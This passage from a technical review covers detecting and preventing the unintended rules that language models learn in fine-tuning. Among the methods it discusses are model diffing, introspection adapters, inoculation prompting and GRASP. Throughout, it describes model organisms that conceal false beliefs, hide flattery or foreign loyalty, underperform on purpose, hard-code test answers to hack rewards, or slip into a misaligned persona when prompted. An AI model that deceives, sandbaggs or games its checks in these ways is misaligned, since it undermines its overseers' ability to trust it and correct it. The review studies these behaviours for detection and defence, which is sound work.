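A grade of 2 often required naming only the general subject. For a model trained on bad medical advice, either "medicine" or "bad advice" was enough. The 91% therefore measures how often the guesses identified what the training data were about, and the 30% is closer to how often they identified what the model had learned.

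Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by making that subject more likely everywhere. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along $\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^T}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

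Removing the traces raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, which is consistent with the traces having made those models worse at predicting other text.

Mixing in other data removed most of the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 for any model. Some models also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, but the others lost much less. General chat training left little or no trace. A model can therefore learn an unwanted rule that this method does not detect.

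In a discussion under an earlier blog post on the work, the researchers reported finding the traces in fully fine-tuned models too, so the traces don't depend on LoRA.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need access to a model's activations, only the scores the model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mix of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one.

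Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold and conceal 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score responses during training. The most frequent tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have to guess the rest of the belief. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

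### Getting a description in words

A learned rule has to be stated in a sentence, so a list of tokens that suggests a subject isn't enough. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. They first made 4,660 fine-tuned models, each of which brought up a particular topic when a prompt contained a secret code, and then trained one adapter across all of them to name the topic. On 100 new models, the models' answers with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained on hidden topics did not work on models trained on news stories, or vice versa.

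*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and a wider range of behaviours, with about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The adapter was tested on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour such as flattery or loyalty to a foreign government. An AI agent with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool, when an attempt counted as correct if any of ten guesses was right. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. When applied to the model with 52 false beliefs, it stated 16 of them, compared with two for the model alone. It never mentioned the overall aim of getting high reward scores.

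The adapter also describes behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that do this, but also in 15.8% of responses from models that don't, so an auditor can't be confident that a single such description is true.

Researchers had deliberately planted all of these behaviours, whereas a learned interpretation is usually a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, measured how each one's safety had changed in 13 areas, and trained adapters to report the changes. On new models and new areas, the best adapter correctly chose among "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 56.3% of the time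 for versions of Qwen3 14B and 51.9% for versions of Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common answer in the adapter's training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations was competitive with the adapters in some tests.

Another approach is to describe single activations with a natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the autoencoders revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

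Natural language autoencoders can also work on fine-tuned copies of a model without new training. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied them to 12 copies trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoders' descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. When three copies of the same base model processed an identical prompt, the descriptions gave three different words, which suggests that they don't merely rewrite the prompt.

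Describing the difference between two models is harder, because the autoencoder has learned to describe whole activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a description of a difference is trustworthy only if the mapping is compositional, meaning that combining activations combines their meanings predictably.

### What a positive result can't rule out

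Methods that detect planted behaviours may not work as well on models with ordinary fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow training makes their test models unrealistically easy to read, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily a planted behaviour can be read depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. Comparing two detection methods therefore requires testing both on models trained the same way, and preferably repeating the comparison with several training methods.

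Behavioural tests can also mislead, because they can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on every test input. Suppose the company's 50 complaints without "refund" are all long, and its 50 other messages with "refund" are all short. A model that labels only long messages as complaints would score 100% and seem to follow the intended rule. Varying length independently of whether a message is a complaint and whether it contains "refund" would expose the model's rule, but there will always be other features that nobody has varied.

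Descriptions of internal features have a similar weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. A label can pass that test while describing something that merely tends to occur when the feature is active.

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the feature for the task. For example, classifiers could tell subject from object using BERT's activations, yet many fine-tuned copies of BERT relied on word overlap. To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes, as Minder and colleagues did when they replaced the activations along $\delta$. Their result shows that the model used that direction to predict text about baking. They had to measure separately, from the model's answers, whether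 it would also give a user the false baking advice.

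## How can a wrong interpretation be prevented or corrected?

Developers can change the training examples, how much each example counts in the loss, the prompts that go with the examples, or the updates to the model's weights. All four have worked in some experiments. Most require someone to know the unwanted rule in advance, and with some, the model still follows the rule under certain prompts.

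### Letting the model choose what to label

A small share of disambiguating examples can decide which rule a model learns, but someone has to find them. In active learning, the model helps with the search. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small labelled set and then had them score a large pool of unlabelled examples. The score for an input $x$ was

$$a(x) = -\max_i p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $y_i$. Inputs with the highest scores, about which the model was least confident, got labels and joined the training set. The researchers then retrained the original model on the larger set and repeated the process. This is called uncertainty sampling.

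Uncertainty sampling requests labels for the examples whose predicted labels are least certain, so it can find disambiguating examples only if the model has learned to use more than one of the competing features. Suppose a classifier is trained on red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B. If it adds 2 points each for red and square and subtracts 2 each for blue and circle, a red square scores 4, which the usual logistic function converts to a 98% probability of A. A blue square scores 0, which gives a probability of 50%, so it would be selected for labelling. But if the classifier uses only colour, with 4 points for red and −4 for blue, it assigns a blue square a 98% probability of B, and the blue square wouldn't be selected.

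It beat random choice on all four of the main datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Labels that random choice needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | 11 | 5 times as many |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 times as many |
| Treeperson | Whether a photograph contains a person | 2 | 1.6 times as many |
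| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | 1 | 1.3 times as many |

Most of the Waterbirds gain came from birds on the "wrong" background, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The model chose these pictures for labelling much more often than random selection would have, although nothing in the data marked the background. The advantage shrank when Tamkin and colleagues made such pictures more common, which supports their view that it came from resolving ambiguity.

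Image models that started from random weights either gained nothing from uncertainty sampling or did worse with it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the competing features easier to separate. They trained linear classifiers to identify both the bird type and the background from a model's internal representations. The classifiers were right 40% of the time with a pre-trained model and 31% without pre-training, compared with 25% for guessing among the four combinations. The difference fits their suggestion but seems too small to be the whole explanation.

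Pre-training on the wrong kind of data may not help. On tissue samples and satellite images, which differ a lot from the models' pre-training pictures, uncertainty sampling was no better than choosing examples at random and sometimes worse. Uncertainty sampling also needs reliable labels and a pool with examples that distinguish between the possible interpretations. If every unlabelled object is a red square or a blue circle, labelling more of them won't show whether the task is about colour or shape.

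### Giving rare groups more weight

When the disambiguating examples are already in the training set, developers can make them count for more. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which the creators of Waterbirds applied to neural networks in 2019, divides the data into groups $g$ and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

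For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that uses only the background and is always 95% confident has a loss of about 0.05 on the matched pictures and 3.0 on the mismatched ones. With 5% mismatched pictures, its average loss is 0.20. Suppose another classifier uses the bird, which is harder to classify, and has a loss of 0.25 on every group. Ordinary training selects the background classifier because its average loss is lower, at 0.20 instead of 0.25. Group DRO selects the bird classifier because its worst group loss is lower, at 0.25 instead of 3.0.

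A large network can undo this advantage by memorizing the mismatched pictures, since every group's training loss is then close to zero. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization or early stopping to work well on such networks.

A method from 2022 takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It relies on the network already representing the intended feature and only giving it too little weight. That is plausible for BERT, which represents who did what to whom even when it bases its answers on word overlap.

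Both methods normally require someone to label the groups, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give as a reason to look for alternatives. Labelling is now less of an obstacle for text classifiers, because the automatic search in *UNMASK* found groups that worked about as well as hand-labelled ones. Groups are harder to define when a model writes free text. The recent studies of inoculation prompting and GRASP, discussed below, did not use group DRO or last-layer retraining as baselines, so it is hard to say how the older methods compare.

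### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the training responses unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They omit the instruction when the model is in use. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English, often still in capitals.

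The instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how far an instruction explains a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by comparing the response's probability with and without the instruction:

$$A = \log \frac{p(y \mid x \text{ with the instruction})}{p(y \mid x \text{ alone})}$$

Suppose that, before training, the instruction raises the model's probability of answering in Spanish from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss from the choice of language then falls from 6.9 to 0.1, so training does little to make Spanish more likely. The model still gives capital letters a low probability, so it learns to use them.

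The persona account gives the same prediction for insecure code. In the earlier two-persona example, flawed code raised the probability of the malicious persona from 0.01 to 0.31. If a prompt has already raised that probability to 0.95, the same code can add only about 0.05.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5 7B on responses from an "evil" persona. Inoculation prompts, which asked for evil behaviour, lowered the training loss on those responses. They also brought the part of the gradient that strengthened the evil direction in the model's activations close to zero, while neutral prompts did not. Models trained with neutral or random prompts kept at least 95% of the evil behaviour, so changing the training prompt was not enough by itself to prevent it. But directly removing the part of the gradient that strengthened the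 evil direction left inoculation's protection intact, so the effect on that part can't be the whole mechanism.

### Results on shortcuts and misalignment

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to classify restaurant reviews with the same ambiance shortcut as in Africa and Mani's experiments. Tags in the prompt named the topics of each review, which made the shortcut easy to learn. The test data reversed the pattern. When the training prompts included an instruction that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, the model recovered, in the best case, most of the accuracy it had lost to the shortcut. Instructions about food or shoe size were much less effective.

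They also trained a Qwen model on programming solutions that all passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although the training data contained no correct general solutions. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow the task format from the bad solutions.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In the ambiance task, how strongly a prompt did this correlated at 0.90 with how well it worked, but the correlations in three other settings were only 0.57 to 0.69. When they trained a model on conversations with users who were always right, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later tendency to agree with wrong answers. Changing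 "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

Tan and colleagues found that one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, inoculation often didn't stop the reward hacking itself. Both results can hold because a model can keep cheating at code without becoming malicious elsewhere.

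Inoculation seems better at preventing a trait than at removing one. When Grant and colleagues trained an already strongly evil model on more evil data, inoculation prompts lowered its evil score by only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with training without a defence. Preventative steering, which adds an evil direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, lowered the score by 61.0 points. The researchers sampled from three prompts, but a single fixed prompt worked somewhat better in a milder case.

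Inoculation and preventative steering can also block habits the developer wants. When the evil training responses were in capitals, a model trained without either defence used capitals for 99% of its letters, compared with 55% after inoculation and 51% after preventative steering.

### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave when the prompt looks like the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, without naming him, and used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the rate for inoculated models was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite,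 often brought the persona back.

These results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer prompts that triggered misalignment. Training a model on its own responses also helped. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also stopped prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt from triggering misalignment, but this improvement did not carry over reliably to other models.

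The wording of a prompt does not reliably predict whether it will act as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models and tested them with many system prompts. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged 1.2% misaligned answers without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Prompts tended to be stronger triggers if they produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between activation similarity and trigger strength was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter models. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation, which probably inflates the activation results, and they did not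 change the activations to test for cause and effect.

Moving inoculation to an earlier stage doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to a new token before the main fine-tuning began. The misalignment rate was still 0.21 without a cue and rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

### Adding clean examples or an adapter

Part of the weakness may come from putting the inoculation prompt on every example, since the model then gets no training on how to respond without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets where 95% of the responses had both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% had only the wanted one. They repeated these clean examples until they made up 25% of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and put the inoculation prompt on the rest.

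On average across six combinations of model and traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples while inoculating everything helped less, so the varied prompts account for some of the improvement. The clean examples distinguish between two interpretations because they fit "show the unwanted trait only when asked" but contradict "always show it".

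When unwanted responses got into the clean set by mistake, the trait appeared more often under ordinary prompts. Mistakenly putting clean responses under the inoculation prompt had little effect on how often it appeared there, so treating doubtful examples as unwanted is safer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced these mistakes at random, whereas a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle cases.

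Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, held it fixed while a second adapter learned the task, and then removed the first adapter. The method also works for behaviour that no prompt can bring out. In one experiment, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, and the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher.

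Some prompts brought the trait back after inoculation prompting. In three tests with such prompts, the basic version of this method created no new triggers, but it suppressed some of the wanted trait. Across nine setups, inoculation adapters had the best average trade-offs, but the margins of error were too wide to show how large the advantage was. A penalty for departing from the original model's responses, similar to persona-preserving regularization, did worst of the methods compared.

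### Removing a concept during training

Other methods act inside the model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model learns the task. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, an activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = (I - UU^T)\,h$$

Removing a concept's directions during fine-tuning stops the model from using that concept to lower its loss, so training is less likely to strengthen it. However, someone has to identify the directions first, and the model also loses any useful information they carry. In Nadaf's experiments, removing persona directions prevented the model from learning even the narrow task.

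Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that training should leave the concept in place but prevent the model from relying on it more. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest direction in the change $\Delta W$. This consists of an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$, known as the top singular vectors.
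3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the start, removing that direction from each gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^T \rangle\, uv^T$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results. If $u$ and $v$ are both $(1, 0)$, then $uv^T$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ becomes one with rows $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. Training can't change the top left weight, so it keeps its pre-trained value.

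### What GRASP assumes

The strongest direction could come from the task instead of the unwanted trait, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions. The trait has to push the weights in the same direction in every example, though the size of the push can vary. The task has to be complex enough to spread its effect over many directions. And the trait has to be much less likely than the task under the pre-trained model, so that it produces larger gradients.

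With these assumptions, they prove that the top singular vectors match the trait's true vectors, $u_S$ and $v_S$, to within a limit. For a very large dataset it is

$$|u^T u_S| \cdot |v^T v_S| \geq 1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S \sqrt{r_T}}$$

where $\|\mu_T\|$ is the size of the task's average gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ is the average size of the trait's, and $r_T$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the trait's gradient is five times as large and the task uses 16 directions, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. If the two gradients are equally large and the task uses four directions, the limit is 0 and guarantees nothing.

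Every matrix has a strongest direction, and GRASP's algorithm would remove it even when the method's assumptions fail. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that the method correctly finds no trait in that case, but this is true of the theorem, not the algorithm. They suggest inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it. So although GRASP needs no labels for the trait, someone still has to judge whether the direction is unwanted.

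### What GRASP achieved

The largest test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. Here a higher task score means more insecure code, since that is what the training data teach:

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions (coherent answers only) | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
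| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score. It also kept 97% of the increase in insecure code over the model's 39.9% rate before fine-tuning. Removing a direction found from labelled examples of misalignment worked at first, but misaligned answers rose from 0.6% to 3.3% with a second pass through the data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model learned another way to represent the misaligned persona.

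In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without weakening the narrow behaviour. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions left 1.3% of answers misaligned but followed the narrow task better. With 800 test answers, that difference in misalignment is about six answers, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

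The last experiment used real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics by 0.137, and GRASP reduced the increase to 0.061. Both methods made the model worse at its main task, giving financial advice. The quality of its advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

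### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it changes | What developers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Which examples get labels | A varied pool and reliable labels | The model may be confidently wrong |
| Group DRO | The weight of each group | Group labels for the training data | Large networks can memorise small groups |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer | A small set balanced across groups | The model must already represent the intended feature |
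| Inoculation prompting | The training prompts | A prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour | Similar prompts can bring it back |
| Inoculation with clean examples | The prompts and how often examples repeat | A small set free of the unwanted behaviour | Bad examples in the clean set |
| Inoculation adapter | The weights present during training | Separate data that show the unwanted behaviour | It can suppress wanted behaviour too |
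| CAFT | The activations during training | Directions for the unwanted concept | The concept may also be useful |
| GRASP | The gradients | A judgement about the strongest direction | That direction may be the task |

Only active learning, GRASP and consistency training can start without a description of the unwanted rule, and consistency training left the ambiance shortcut about as strong as before in most experiments. Detection therefore matters for prevention too, because a developer who has found the rule in one fine-tuned model can choose a remedy before training the next.

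### Which remedies could help with literal translation?

Literal translation is a harder case because the unwanted pattern is in the correct answers. Polishing or filtering the references addresses this directly. The studies in this section did not test their methods on literal translation, but their results suggest which ones might work.

Active learning could find sentences for which the model is about equally likely to produce a literal or a natural translation. That would help only if the translators then wrote natural references for those sentences, and many existing references are literal.

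Group DRO could make matters worse. In the earlier invented example, 40% of the references used a literal verb, and ordinary training moved the model's probability $p$ for that verb towards 0.4. If the literal and natural references are the two groups, their losses at the verb are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$. Group DRO minimizes the larger loss, which would move $p$ to 0.5 and make the model more literal. The method protects small groups, and here the smaller group is the one the developer doesn't want the model to imitate. Retraining the last layer on natural references alone makes more sense, since GPT-4's polished translations show that at least some models can write naturally.

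GRASP's assumptions also fit this case badly. It assumes that literal wording is harder for the pre-trained model to predict than the task is, but Kunz and colleagues found that pre-trained models already tend towards stiff translations when given the source. Liu and colleagues found that literal translations gave a lower training loss than idiomatic ones. The strongest direction in the weight change may therefore reflect translation more than literalness. CAFT avoids this problem if someone finds a direction for literalness, but accuracy also depends on staying close to the source, so removing that direction could make translations less accurate.

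Inoculation looks more promising. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, and the model then reliably answered in French. A developer could add "Translate word for word" to the literal references and leave the natural ones with the ordinary prompt. Inoculation requires a model that can already do what the added instruction asks, and most models can translate word for word on request. Translators or an automatic index would have to sort the references, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest marking the doubtful ones as literal.

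The obvious risk is that "Translate word for word" and "Translate" are similar requests and may produce similar activations. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, similar activations made unwanted behaviour more likely to return. The natural references would help the model tell the two prompts apart. An inoculation adapter avoids the resemblance, and language models can easily write the literal translations needed to train one.

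Li and colleagues' retraining experiment could be adapted to test both ideas. One model would learn from the original references with the literal ones marked, another, with an adapter attached, from the same references, and a third from polished references. Translators would rank the outputs for naturalness and check them for changes of meaning. If marking the references worked about as well as polishing them, developers could improve the style without having another model rewrite the references, which might introduce errors.
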